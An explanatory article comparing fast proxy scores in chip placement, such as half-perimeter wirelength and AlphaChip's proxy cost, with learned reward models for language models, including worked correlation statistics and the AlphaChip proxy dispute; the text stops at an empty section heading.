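# Fast proxies and final signoff in chip design, and what they teach about checking reward models

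## How chips and language models are scored before the final check

Physical design is the stage of chip-making where engineers and their software turn a list of circuit components into a layout, a drawing that a factory can manufacture. They decide where every component and wire goes, and they judge the layout mainly by its power, performance and area (PPA). Measuring PPA accurately takes hours, sometimes more than a day, for a single layout. A program searching for a good layout has to compare many thousands of candidates, so it relies on a proxy, a quickly computed score that stands in for the quality that matters.

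Developers of language models face a similar problem. They want responses that people judge to be good, but people cannot read everything a model writes during training. So developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, and use its scores to guide the language model's training. The slower evaluation that a proxy approximates is its ground truth, although signoff analyses and human judges both make errors.

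### From netlist to signoff

Physical design starts from a netlist, a list of the circuit's components and the connections between them. Logic synthesis software generates it from code that engineers write to describe the circuit's behaviour. Most of the components are standard cells, which are small logic gates and storage elements. A few are macros, large ready-made blocks such as memories. *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) collects 20 circuits for testing placement software, with up to 859,382 cells but never more than 136 macros. Each connection is a net, a set of pins that one wire has to join. The netlist specifies which pins belong together but not where they are, so any estimate of wire delay at this point is close to a guess.

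Engineers then set the chip's outline and power grid and choose positions for the macros, which are the big blocks. Much of the research on chip proxies concerns this step, macro placement, because the macros constrain everything that comes after them and engineers don't find out until the end whether the positions were good. Once the macros are placed, software can measure the distances between memories and the gaps left for logic and wiring, though the logic itself hasn't been placed yet.

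OpenROAD, an open-source program that carries a chip design through the whole sequence of design steps, places cells in two passes. A global pass spreads them over the chip, and a detailed pass then shifts them onto legal positions. Every pin now has coordinates, which are enough to estimate the length of every wire and find crowded regions.

Before clock tree synthesis, timing estimates usually assume that the clock, the signal that synchronizes the circuit, reaches every storage element at the same instant. Clock tree synthesis adds the actual wires and buffers (cells that strengthen a signal) that deliver the clock. Some elements then receive it earlier than others, which leaves less time for signals on some paths and more on others. The buffers also take up space.

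Global routing divides the chip into coarse tiles and plans which tiles each wire will cross. Where the plan calls for more wires than a tile has tracks, some wires have to detour, which makes them longer and slower than the placement-stage estimate. Detailed routing then sets the exact shape and layer of each piece of metal. Before this step, a checker can't find shapes that are too close together for the factory's rules, and no one can know for certain which wires run side by side and disturb each other's signals.

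Signoff is the last set of analyses before manufacture. Engineers extract the resistance and capacitance of the wires from the layout and use them to recompute the timing. They also check that the geometry follows the factory's rules, that the layout still matches the netlist, and that the supply voltage does not sag. The chip has to meet its timing requirements at many "corners", each a combination of manufacturing variation, voltage and temperature. Kahng (2018), in *Machine Learning Applications in Physical Design*, put the number of corners at more than 200.

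The final checks are far too slow to run inside an optimiser's loop. *PPAPlace* (Chen and Han, 2026) reports the average time needed to get a result at successive stages on ten circuits. A wirelength estimate took less than 0.01 hours, timing after clock tree synthesis 0.14 hours, timing after global routing 0.20 hours, and timing after detailed routing 3.7 hours. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020), which introduced Google's placer, says that reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, needs hundreds of thousands of examples. At 3.7 hours each, 100,000 evaluations would take 370,000 hours for a single block, which is 42 years on one machine or about a fortnight on a thousand. A full signoff over 200 corners would take even longer. Mirhoseini and colleagues wanted a reward that could be computed in a few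 milliseconds. At five milliseconds each, 100,000 evaluations take about eight minutes.

Signoff timing is impractical for ordinary optimisers inside chip-design tools as well as for learning. These optimisers make small changes, such as swapping one gate for a stronger version, and need a timing result after each. The reasons Kahng lists include the price of tool licences, the time needed to re-analyse a design after a small edit and the number of corners. Design tools therefore have their own faster timing engine, which sometimes reports that a path meets its deadline when the signoff engine finds that it does not.

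### Wirelength and slack

The most common fast estimate of wire length is half-perimeter wirelength, or HPWL. For each net, draw the smallest upright rectangle that contains all its pins, then add the width to the height:

HPWL(net) = (max x − min x) + (max y − min y)

The HPWL of a whole layout is the sum of the HPWLs of its nets. If a net has three pins at (2, 3), (7, 4) and (5, 9), in micrometres, its x coordinates run from 2 to 7 and its y coordinates from 3 to 9, so its HPWL is 5 + 6 = 11 micrometres. For three pins, the HPWL is also the length of the shortest wire that can join them using only horizontal and vertical segments. In this example, the wire's three branches meet at (5, 4) and have lengths of 4, 2 and 5 micrometres, which add up to 11.

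With more pins, HPWL can underestimate the wire length. Four pins at the corners of a square 10 micrometres on a side have an HPWL of 20 micrometres, but the shortest wire joining them is 30 micrometres long. Detours around macros and crowded tiles make real wires longer still. The formula in Mirhoseini and colleagues adds 1 to the width and height of each rectangle, but this raises the total by the same amount for every layout of a given netlist, so it doesn't change which layout scores better. Some researchers use a cruder variant, macro HPWL, which counts only the macros and so can be computed before the cells are placed.

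A chip's performance depends mostly on timing. A signal leaves one storage element, passes through gates and wires, and must reach the next element before a deadline set by the clock. Static timing analysis checks this without simulating the circuit's behaviour. *GAP-LA* (2025), a paper on assigning wires to metal layers, describes the method as treating the circuit as a graph of pins and calculating when a signal arrives at each one. The software looks up each cell's delay in a table and calculates each wire's delay from a simple electrical model. Slack is the required arrival time minus the actual one, so negative slack means the signal is late.

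Suppose the clock allows 1,000 picoseconds and three paths, each ending at a different storage element, take 930, 1,040 and 1,015. Their slacks are +70, −40 and −15. The worst negative slack (WNS) is −40 picoseconds. The total negative slack (TNS) is the sum of the late paths' slacks, −55 picoseconds. The two measures can move in opposite directions. If an optimiser rearranged the layout so that all three paths took 1,030 picoseconds, WNS would improve to −30 and TNS would worsen to −90.

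*Retrieve, Schedule, Reflect* (2026), a paper on language-model agents that tune chip designs, describes how engineers commonly treat slack as a hard constraint that must not fall below zero, because a chip with negative slack may not function. They turn to power and area only after fixing the timing violations. A layout with one badly late path needs fixing before anyone can manufacture it, even if its power consumption is excellent.

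### The proxy cost formula

A chip placer trained by reinforcement learning needs a single score for each layout. In *Placement Optimization with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Goldie and Mirhoseini (2020) write that this score must be fast to compute, preferably in under a second, and must correlate strongly with the true objective; otherwise "we are solving the wrong problem". They also advise combining several approximate measures that each correlate independently with the goal, to reduce the variance of the combined score's error and prevent the optimiser from overfitting to any one measure.

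Google's placer follows that advice. It puts macros on a grid one at a time and receives no reward until the last one is down. A quick routine that treats connections as springs then positions the standard cells. To keep this cheap, the software groups millions of cells into a few thousand clusters and assumes that every wire leaving a cluster starts at its centre. The score of the finished arrangement is the proxy cost, and lower is better:

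proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) worked out the exact definitions of wirelength, density and congestion in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, partly by reverse-engineering, because Google had not published all of the code. Wirelength is the average half-perimeter wirelength per net, divided by the chip's width plus its height. Density is the average over the fullest 10% of grid cells. For congestion, the software draws each net in a simple pattern, such as an L shape when the pins occupy two grid cells, and adds the wiring space that the macros block. It then averages the highest 5% of the resulting congestion values.

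An updated version of the same study gives the components for many layouts. One is a layout of Ariane, a processor design with 133 macros that Google released as a public test case, made by Google's placer starting from weights that the company had already trained on other chips. Its wirelength term is 0.092, its density 0.509 and its congestion 0.829:

0.092 + 0.5 × 0.509 + 0.5 × 0.829 = 0.092 + 0.2545 + 0.4145 = 0.761

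That matches the published total. Wirelength makes up only about 12% of the score, while congestion makes up more than half. Mirhoseini and colleagues left out power and timing because, they argued, wirelength correlates with both and takes much less computation. Later tests have found that proxies of this kind can rank finished designs badly.

The weights matter as much as the terms, and they have varied. Cheng and colleagues report that Google's 2021 article in *Nature* gives 0.01 for both density and congestion, that the released code had 1.0 for density, and that Google's engineers recommended 0.5 for both. The choice of weights can change which layout scores better. A commercial placer's layout of the same Ariane circuit has components of 0.075, 0.743 and 0.999. With weights of 0.5, it scores 0.946, clearly worse than the 0.761 for Google's placer. With weights of 0.01 and the same components,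 the commercial layout scores 0.092, better than the 0.105 for Google's.

The formula has since spread beyond Google. A macro placement contest run by the trading firm Hudson River Trading and the company Partcl ranked its entries by the same weighted sum. In *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)*, naveenvenkat explains that the sum replaces detailed routing, which takes hours and can uncover narrow channels and local shortages of wiring space that make a clean-looking floorplan fail.

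### The reward model

Engineers chose the three terms of the proxy cost and set their weights by hand. Some chip researchers now train a model on examples to produce the score instead. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, attribute most of the gap between reinforcement-learning placers and human experts to reward design. They take finished expert layouts, infer a step-by-step sequence that could have produced each one, and train a reward model on those sequences.

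For language models, learning the score was the obvious approach from the start, because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. Developers collect prompts, have a model produce two or more responses to each, and ask people which response is better. The reward model is usually itself a language model, with its last layer changed to output a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. People supply only choices between responses, so a statistical model has to relate those choices to r(x, y).

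The usual connection is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It makes the probability that a person prefers response A to response B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the probability is 0.73. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of this loss over all comparisons:

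loss = −ln P(preferred response beats rejected response)

The loss is 0.31 if the person in the example chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. The next training step changes the scores more if they chose B, because the correction is larger when the model gave the actual choice a lower probability. If the model already gave that choice a 99% probability, the scores hardly change.

Because the formula uses only differences between scores, adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt would leave every probability and every loss unchanged. A reward of 3.2 therefore has no meaning by itself. We can't tell from it whether a response is acceptable, as we can tell from a slack of +5 picoseconds that a signal is on time.

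Developers use the trained reward model in two ways. The simpler is best-of-n selection, in which the language model, called the "policy" in this role, writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user or evaluator gets the highest-scoring one. This does not change the policy, but it requires generating n responses for every one delivered. The pressure on the proxy also grows with n, because a search through 1,000 responses is more likely than a search through four to find one whose score is too high for its quality.

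The second use is reinforcement learning, which changes the policy so that it produces high-scoring responses in the first place. As in Google's placer, the learned score typically arrives only at the end, when the response is complete. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, the reference policy:

objective = average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

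KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a given prompt it is

KL(policy, reference) = Σ policy(y) × ln( policy(y) / reference(y) )

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose only two responses are possible and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. A policy that has shifted to 0.9 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, which is about 0.37. Real responses are far too numerous to sum over, so training software estimates the divergence from the responses that the policy actually samples.

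The number β sets how heavily drift from the reference policy counts against reward. The policy that maximizes the objective above multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r / β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If one response scores a point higher than another, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. A small β therefore relies on the reward model being right about small differences. This is risky because the people who supplied the comparisons mostly saw responses from the reference policy or something like it, so no human choice directly supports the score of a response unlike those.

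Best-of-n has no explicit penalty for diverging from the original policy, but its divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for n = 4 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Researchers can therefore use divergence to compare how strongly best-of-n and a method with an explicit penalty have optimised. The proxy cost of chip placement has no comparable term, so it does not penalise a layout for being unlike any built before.

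### Fidelity

Side by side, the two sequences look like this.

| Step | Chip layout | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | An arrangement of macros | A response to a prompt |
| Fast score | Proxy cost | Reward model's score |
| Optimiser | Simulated annealing or reinforcement learning | Best-of-n or reinforcement learning with a KL penalty |
| Checks in between | Timing after clock tree synthesis, after global routing and after detailed routing | No fixed series |
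| Final check | Signoff, with pass marks | Human judgment, with no agreed pass mark |

In both columns, the fast score is useful to the extent that it ranks candidates correctly. When an optimiser uses a proxy cost, the layout with the lower cost must be the better chip, but the cost need not equal any physical quantity. Chen and Han apply the same standard when choosing training data for a timing predictor. The labels must rank placements consistently with the result after detailed routing. Fidelity is therefore how well a proxy's ranking matches the ground truth's ranking on the candidates the optimiser produces.

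The final condition in that definition matters because a proxy can have high agreement with the ground truth over a broad sample, most of it mediocre, and still be useless for choosing among the few candidates that anyone would consider building. Suppose the proxy ranks four layouts A, B, C, D from best to worst, while the ground truth ranks them B, A, C, D. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, a pairwise agreement of 83%. But an optimiser discards C and D early and then mostly compares layouts like A and B, which the proxy ranks in the wrong order. Similarly, a reward model can reliably separate good answers from gibberish and still be useless once the policy has stopped producing gibberish.

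The two columns may be similar enough for one field to borrow from the other, but there are reasons to doubt it. Kahng points out that a fast timing engine and a signoff engine apply the same laws of physics to the same data and disagree largely because accuracy requires more computation. A reward model is a statistical fit to a sample of people's choices, rather than a faster calculation of what a person would conclude, and those people may disagree with one another. Chip designers' correlation studies could still work despite that difference while their safety margins do not, or the reverse, so each practice needs its own test against evidence from language models.

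## Testing whether a chip proxy predicts the finished layout

Chip designers test a proxy by computing it for a set of layouts, running each layout through routing and timing analysis, and checking how well the proxy correlates with the final measurements. Reported results range from close agreement to worse than chance. Most of the variation comes from the choice of proxy and final measurement, but some comes from how researchers chose the layouts.

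### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

A correlation coefficient condenses the comparison into a number between −1 and +1. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line. If x is the proxy value of a layout and y its final measurement, then

r = Σ(x − mean x)(y − mean y) / √( Σ(x − mean x)² × Σ(y − mean y)² )

Pearson's r uses the actual sizes of the numbers, so one extreme layout can decide the result. Spearman's ρ avoids this by replacing each value with its rank and then applying the same formula to the ranks. If no two layouts tie, the formula simplifies to

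ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of layouts and d is the difference between a layout's two ranks.

Kendall's tau counts pairs instead. A pair of layouts is concordant if the proxy and the final measurement favour the same one, and discordant if they favour different ones. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Without ties, every pair is one or the other, so C + D equals the total number of pairs, and the share of pairs on which the two measures agree is

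pairwise agreement = C / (C + D) = (1 + tau) / 2

A tau of 0 therefore means 50% agreement, the same as tossing a coin, and a tau of 0.4 means 70%. Tau suits proxies well because fidelity concerns only how they rank candidates. Ties slightly complicate the conversion from tau to percentage agreement because a tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant.

### Two circuits worked by hand

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues took macro placements from several sources and finished them all with the same commercial tools. They report the results in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, with text that runs to late 2025). One of their circuits is BlackParrot, a four-core processor with 220 macros, built with NanGate45, an open library of 45-nanometre cells. The table lists the six placements in order of proxy cost.

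| Source of the placement | Proxy cost | TNS (ns) | Rank by proxy | Rank by TNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | −3,012.8 | 1 | 6 |
| Google's placer, starting from Google's trained weights | 0.970 | −1,486.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Commercial placer | 1.024 | −356.2 | 3 | 2 |
| Google's placer, trained from scratch | 1.057 | −1,203.4 | 4 | 4 |
| RePlAce, an academic placer | 1.151 | −868.0 | 5 | 3 |
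| Human expert | 1.263 | −321.9 | 6 | 1 |

Six layouts make 15 pairs. Simulated annealing has the best proxy cost and the worst TNS, so all five of its pairs are discordant. The second layout has worse TNS than the four below it, which adds four more. The commercial placer's layout beats two of the three below it on TNS, for two concordant pairs and one discordant. The last three layouts form three pairs among themselves, all discordant. That makes C = 2 and D = 13:

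tau = (2 − 13) / 15 = −0.73

The layout with the better proxy score also has the better TNS in 13% of pairs. If we reverse the sign of TNS so that lower is better for both TNS and the proxy, Spearman's ρ for the same six rows is −0.83 and Pearson's r is −0.79.

The proxy cost goes wrong in its density and congestion terms. The simulated-annealing layout and the human expert's layout have the same wirelength term, 0.054, but density and congestion make the human's total cost 0.385 higher. Both layouts finished routing without breaking the factory's rules, and the human's had 10% less wire and about a ninth of the total negative slack. The proxy had penalized crowding that the router could handle. The wirelength term alone ranks 12 of the 13 pairs of layouts it doesn't tie in the same order as routed wirelength, whereas the full proxy cost does so for only 6 of 15.

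MemPool Group, a larger circuit with 324 macros, gives a less extreme result in the same 45-nanometre library. The six placements, in order of proxy cost, have TNS ranks of 5, 2, 6, 1, 3 and 4. Seven pairs are concordant and eight are discordant, so tau is −1/15, or −0.07, and the proxy ranks these placements about as well as chance would.

Two circuits can illustrate a failure, but they don't prove a general one. If the proxy and TNS were unrelated, BlackParrot would have a 2.8% chance of giving two or fewer concordant pairs, since 20 of the 720 possible orderings of six layouts do so. The study tested several circuits, which makes it more likely that at least one would give such a result by luck. When Cheng and colleagues built BlackParrot in a commercial 12-nanometre technology, the placements from the same six sources gave eight concordant pairs and seven discordant, a tau of +0.07.

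### Wirelength predicts wiring better than timing

Cheng and colleagues also tested a larger sample from a single placer. They trained Google's placer from scratch on Ariane, the 133-macro processor, in ASAP7, an open academic 7-nanometre technology. They then collected 30 placements with a proxy cost below 1.0 and finished the layout for each. Tau between proxy cost and routed wirelength was 0.40, so the proxy ordered about 70% of pairs correctly. For WNS, tau was 0.05, or about 53% of pairs. When two rankings of 30 items are unrelated, tau varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.13, so the wirelength result is very unlikely to be chance, while the WNS result is indistinguishable from no relationship.

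This difference makes sense because HPWL counts every micrometre of wire equally, while WNS depends only on the latest path. Suppose an optimiser shortens a thousand unimportant nets by one micrometre each and lengthens one net on that path by 200 micrometres. HPWL improves by 800 micrometres, but WNS gets worse.

Wang and colleagues found the same mismatch between proxy and final results across many more circuits. They ran six AI-based macro placers, plus the default placer in OpenROAD, through a complete open-source flow on their 20 circuits, and reported each result relative to OpenROAD's. WireMask-EA, an evolutionary placer, reduced macro HPWL by 35%, the most of any method, but its routed wirelength was 10% longer than OpenROAD's. AutoDMP, a placer from Nvidia, shortened the routed wires by 5%, but its TNS was 54% worse. MaskPlace, which uses reinforcement learning, had by far the highest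 macro HPWL, 68% above OpenROAD's, but also the best TNS of the seven placers.

On one version of Ariane, AutoDMP had the lowest macro HPWL and the shortest routed wires, but its TNS was nearly eight times as bad as MaskPlace's. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the timing-repair tool inserting fewer buffers into AutoDMP's layout, which saved area and power but left more paths late. A layout's final timing therefore depends partly on how a later tool changes it, which no wirelength formula includes.

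They also tested placers for standard cells, with a similar result. DREAMPlace, a widely used placer that runs on graphics processors, achieved 2% lower HPWL than OpenROAD but had 4.7 times the total negative slack. Macro HPWL had a weak Pearson correlation with routed wirelength, while the HPWL of the full netlist had a very strong one. Routed wirelength correlated only weakly with worst or total negative slack, so even a proxy that predicted wirelength perfectly would predict timing poorly.

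Xue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *BBOPlace-Bench*, used five search methods, including simulated annealing, a genetic algorithm and Bayesian optimisation, to tune DREAMPlace's settings for low full-netlist HPWL on eight industrial circuits. They then measured the routing and timing of each method's best layout of each circuit. Particle swarm optimisation, which moves a population of candidates toward the best ones found so far, produced the shortest routed wires on five circuits, and the genetic algorithm did so on the other three. Bayesian optimisation had the best WNS on three circuits, but on those three it also had the longest wires of the five methods.

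Across the 40 layouts, Xue and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of −0.10 between routed wirelength and WNS, and −0.65 between routed wirelength and TNS. If wirelength is a good proxy, these correlations should be negative, because longer wires should go with lower slack. The −0.65 largely reflects one circuit, as the discussion of pooling below explains, so it is weaker evidence for wirelength as a proxy for TNS than it appears.

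### The same proxy in a different tool

In *EGGPlacer* (October 2026), Zhou, Liu and colleagues studied how much a proxy's ability to predict the finished layout depends on the software that computes it. EGGPlacer is a diffusion model, which starts from random macro positions and refines them in many small steps. During those steps, it can use guidance from an analytical placer, which estimates where the standard cells would go, and from a model of heat. Switching each kind of guidance on or off gives four variants. The researchers ran all four on 20 circuits with three random seeds and averaged over the seeds, which left 80 observations. They compared three wirelength proxies with the wirelength after routing.

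Macro HPWL had a Spearman correlation of −0.47 with routed wirelength (95% confidence interval −0.69 to −0.21), so ranking the variants by macro HPWL was worse than ranking them at random. On average, adding only the analytical guidance raised macro HPWL by 42% but cut routed wirelength by 6%, probably because the guidance made the model leave room for the standard cells, which macro HPWL does not account for. That one change explains much of the negative correlation, but macro HPWL was still a poor guide to whether to add the guidance. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the relationship would hold for other placers.

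The other two proxies were both full-netlist HPWL, measured in different tools. For the first, DREAMPlace placed the standard cells around the fixed macros. For the second, OpenROAD placed them, and the same tool flow then routed the layout. The two proxies gave quite different results, even though the placers use closely related mathematics.

| Proxy | Spearman's ρ with routed wirelength | Pairwise agreement |
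|---|---|---|
| Full HPWL from DREAMPlace | 0.660 | 72.5% |
| Full HPWL from the OpenROAD flow | 0.918 | 91.7% |

With four variants of each of the 20 circuits, there are 120 within-circuit pairs. DREAMPlace's HPWL ordered 87 of them correctly and OpenROAD's ordered 110. The two HPWL measures disagreed on 31 pairs and ranked the same variant best on only eight of the 20 circuits.

Only DREAMPlace's macro positions carry over to OpenROAD, which places the cells again before routing. DREAMPlace's HPWL therefore accurately measures a different layout from the one that gets built. Some of the apparent error in the HPWL formula comes from this difference between layouts. Designers can remove that part without a better formula by computing HPWL in the flow that will finish the chip, but they then have to run that flow's placement stage for every candidate. Measurements from even later stages also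 come closer to final timing.

Full-netlist HPWL remains a standard search objective. In *See it to Place it*, Uchendu, Goel and colleagues (2026) gave a vision-language model pictures of earlier placements and had it suggest regions for the macros. Their search used up to 2,000 attempts per circuit and kept the placements with low full-netlist HPWL. This guidance improved DREAMPlace's results on all eight circuits, by up to 4.4%. The correlation studies suggest that gains like these should carry over fairly well to routed wirelength, especially if the same tools finish the chip. These gains are much weaker evidence of better timing.

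### The dispute over AlphaChip

Google's team described its chip placer, which it later named AlphaChip, in *Nature* in 2021. The team claimed that its layouts matched or beat human ones in "all key metrics, including power consumption, performance and chip area", although the placer's reward contains only wirelength, density and congestion. Google's researchers and their critics have long argued about, among other things, whether that reward is a good proxy for the key metrics.

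Google's case rests mostly on outcomes. The *Nature* paper compared AlphaChip's layouts with those of human experts and RePlAce on timing, power, area and wirelength, which Google's team measured after global routing. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) adds a blind study from May 2020 on 20 blocks of Google's AI chip, the TPU. The engineer responsible for each block ranked anonymous layouts by their final quality, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the remaining blocks tied. Google has since used AlphaChip's layouts in three generations of TPU, including 25 blocks of the Trillium chip. After a second review, *Nature* published an addendum in 2024, which Goldie and colleagues say upheld the work.

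If a search guided by the proxy produces layouts that experts prefer, the proxy must be of some use. But we can't infer from this how well it ranks good layouts against each other. Engineers also check layouts before manufacture, so any layout that reaches a chip has already passed tests that the proxy omits. The TPU blocks are proprietary, so outsiders can't use them to compute the correlation between proxy scores and final results.

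Cheng and colleagues tested the proxy more directly in their original 2023 study, which compared proxy cost with the final measurements for Ariane in 45-nanometre technology and found poor agreement. In a 2024 critique in *Communications of the ACM*, Igor Markov combined that study with an unpublished manuscript from inside Google, in which simulated annealing outperformed AlphaChip, and accused the *Nature* paper of irreproducible methods. Goldie and colleagues reject the accusation and point out that Markov co-authored the manuscript and that his article contains no original data. This exchange adds little about the proxy, because showing that simulated annealing minimises the same cost better than reinforcement learning does not show whether lowering that cost improves the finished layout.

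The table gives Kendall's tau between proxy cost and each final measurement, both in the original study, as Goldie and colleagues reproduce it, and in the updated study.

| Final measurement | Original: 45 nm, proxy cost under 0.9 | Updated: 7 nm, proxy cost under 1.0 | Pairwise agreement, updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed wirelength | 0.257 | 0.402 | 70.1% |
| Power | 0.048 | 0.320 | 66.0% |
| WNS | 0.200 | 0.051 | 52.6% |
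| TNS | 0.048 | 0.090 | 54.5% |
| Standard-cell area | −0.010 | 0.058 | 52.9% |

Goldie and colleagues replied that the original study's correlations were weak but positive for everything except area, which Google treats as a hard constraint and does not optimise. They argued that weak correlation is normal for proxies in machine learning, and gave the example of language models, which learn by guessing the next word. The study had also discarded every placement with a proxy cost of 0.9 or more, which excluded most of its own results, and gave no reason for doing so. It used a single circuit in an old technology, where congestion behaves differently and the density and congestion weights probably need adjusting. They added that AutoDMP's developers had used similar costs and found that they correlate with final metrics.

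The updated study answers the objection about old technology fairly well. It uses ASAP7, a 7-nanometre technology, although ASAP7 is academic and differs from the commercial process Google uses. The request for different weights is also weaker here, because the weights of 0.5 came from Google's own engineers. Cheng and colleagues also tried to use Google's public 7-nanometre version of Ariane, but its files lack the timing and layout information needed to finish the chip.

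They also responded to the broader complaint that they had trained AlphaChip too little. They doubled the suggested number of training iterations, used many more machines to collect experience, and added runs that started from Google's released weights. However, all 30 placements in the correlation study came from runs trained from scratch. The study also still covers one circuit and has a cutoff, now at 1.0.

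At 7 nanometres every coefficient is positive, so Goldie and colleagues' description of the relationship as weak but positive still holds. The coefficients for wirelength and power rose considerably, but the one for worst negative slack (WNS) fell, and with 30 placements neither timing coefficient is distinguishable from zero. Cheng and colleagues conclude that relying on this proxy as an optimisation target "is not a sound physical design strategy". That seems too strong for 30 placements of one circuit, given that the proxy correlates with wirelength and power, but the evidence supports not using it to choose between two good layouts on timing.

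The comparison with next-word prediction is less persuasive. A language model learns from an enormous number of words, so noise in individual guesses largely averages out, but a chip designer chooses one layout, and an error in that choice doesn't average out. Weak correlation may be tolerable while a placer is learning which arrangements are hopeless and still be a serious problem when the designer picks the final one.

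### Restricted range

Goldie and colleagues' complaint about the cutoff points to a real statistical effect. Suppose a layout's true quality equals its proxy value plus an independent error. If the proxy values have standard deviation s and the errors have standard deviation e, the Pearson correlation between proxy and quality is

r = s / √(s² + e²)

With s = 3 and e = 1, the correlation is 0.95. If we keep only a narrow band of proxy values with s = 0.5, it drops to 0.45. The proxy's error is unchanged, but the differences it has to detect are smaller.

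A researcher can therefore make the same proxy look good by including terrible layouts or bad by excluding them. Fidelity concerns the candidates the optimiser produces, so a cutoff like Cheng and colleagues' is defensible as long as they present the result as a finding about layouts the proxy scores well.

Removing the cutoff would not necessarily improve the proxy's results, either. The updated study also has seven layouts of Ariane in ASAP7 from different sources. Four have proxy costs below 1.0, and the proxy orders five of their six pairs correctly on TNS. The other three, from RePlAce, the commercial placer and a human expert, have costs between 1.23 and 1.47. Across all seven, tau is −0.24, because the human's layout has the highest proxy cost and the best TNS. The formula above assumes that the error is unrelated to the proxy value. That assumption fails here because people and commercial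 tools arrange macros in ways that the density and congestion terms penalise but that work well in the finished layout.

### Pooled circuits

A large circuit has more wire than a small one, and usually more late paths. If a researcher plots both circuits together, wirelength and TNS will appear related even if wirelength doesn't predict which layout of a given circuit is better. An optimiser only compares layouts of the same circuit, so this correlation doesn't help it.

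The −0.65 correlation that Xue and colleagues report, for example, comes largely from one of their eight circuits, superblue10. It has about 140 metres of routed wire, compared with an average of 77 metres for the others, and its TNS is more than four times as bad as their average. Without its five layouts, the correlation across the other 35 is about +0.14, which is weak and in the wrong direction. The correlation within superblue10 is also in the wrong direction, at about +0.54, and the layout with the shortest wires has the worst TNS, though five layouts are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

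Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by dividing each measurement by its geometric mean over the four variants of the same circuit, then taking logarithms. Every circuit then has the same average, and only differences between its own variants remain. Counting concordant pairs only within a circuit also works and needs no scaling. With either method, the number of independent circuits matters more than the number of points. Zhou and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole circuits to compute their confidence intervals, which is partly why the interval for DREAMPlace's HPWL is as wide as 0.41 to 0.84 despite the 80 observations.

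### Noisy outcomes

The final measurement can also be less stable than the proxy. Cheng and colleagues ran simulated annealing on Ariane in ASAP7 with ten random seeds and finished all ten layouts. Proxy cost ranged only from 0.912 to 0.943, while total negative slack (TNS) ranged from −37.3 to −141.1 nanoseconds. The two layouts at opposite ends of that TNS range had nearly equal proxy costs, 0.923 and 0.928. Kendall's tau between proxy cost and TNS across the ten layouts was about 0.29.

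WNS can be even more erratic because it depends on one path. In a related test, Cheng and colleagues varied the seed of the step that groups standard cells into clusters. Four of the five resulting layouts had a WNS between −95 and −104 picoseconds, and the fifth had −398. The fifth layout's proxy cost was 0.937, against 0.917 to 0.923 for the others. The proxy therefore ranked it last, but the small gap in cost did not indicate a fourfold difference in WNS. In a small correlation study, a single layout like this can change Pearson's r greatly.

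Noise in the final measurement lowers the correlation that even a perfect proxy can achieve. If a share q of the variation in measured total negative slack would reappear when the same layouts went through the flow again, the highest expected Pearson correlation is √q, or 0.71 when q = 0.5. A researcher who measures a correlation of 0.6 under those conditions may well reject a very good proxy.

We can't estimate q from the seed study, because each seed produced a different macro placement. Some of the spread in TNS must be accidental, but some may be real differences in quality that the proxy misses. Such a spread can also correlate with the proxy. When the same researchers trained Google's placer from scratch nine times on this circuit, proxy cost ranged only from 0.934 to 0.965, but tau between proxy cost and TNS was about 0.72, far above the 0.09 they found for their 30 placements. Estimates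 this far apart are a reason to distrust any single small study, whether the correlation it reports is strong or weak.

Measuring q would require finishing the same macro placement several times with trivial changes, such as a clock period one picosecond longer or shorter. Cheng and colleagues observed that changes this small can alter what the commercial placer and RePlAce produce. Averaging over the repeats would remove much of the noise. But at the 3.7 hours that Chen and Han report for timing after detailed routing, finishing 30 placements five times each would take 555 hours, or about 23 days on one machine, for a single circuit.

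## Testing whether a reward model predicts human judgment and training results

A chip proxy guides the search for a finished layout, so that layout is the obvious target for a correlation study. Reward models have more than one use, so researchers have three things to test: whether the reward model picks the response that a person picked, whether it picks good responses in best-of-n selection, and whether a policy trained on its scores improves. Most published scores cover only accuracy, which is agreement with human choices on a fixed set of pairs, because measuring it takes one pass over a dataset and no training. Accuracy predicts best-of-n results fairly well but predicts training results much less reliably.

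### Agreement with people

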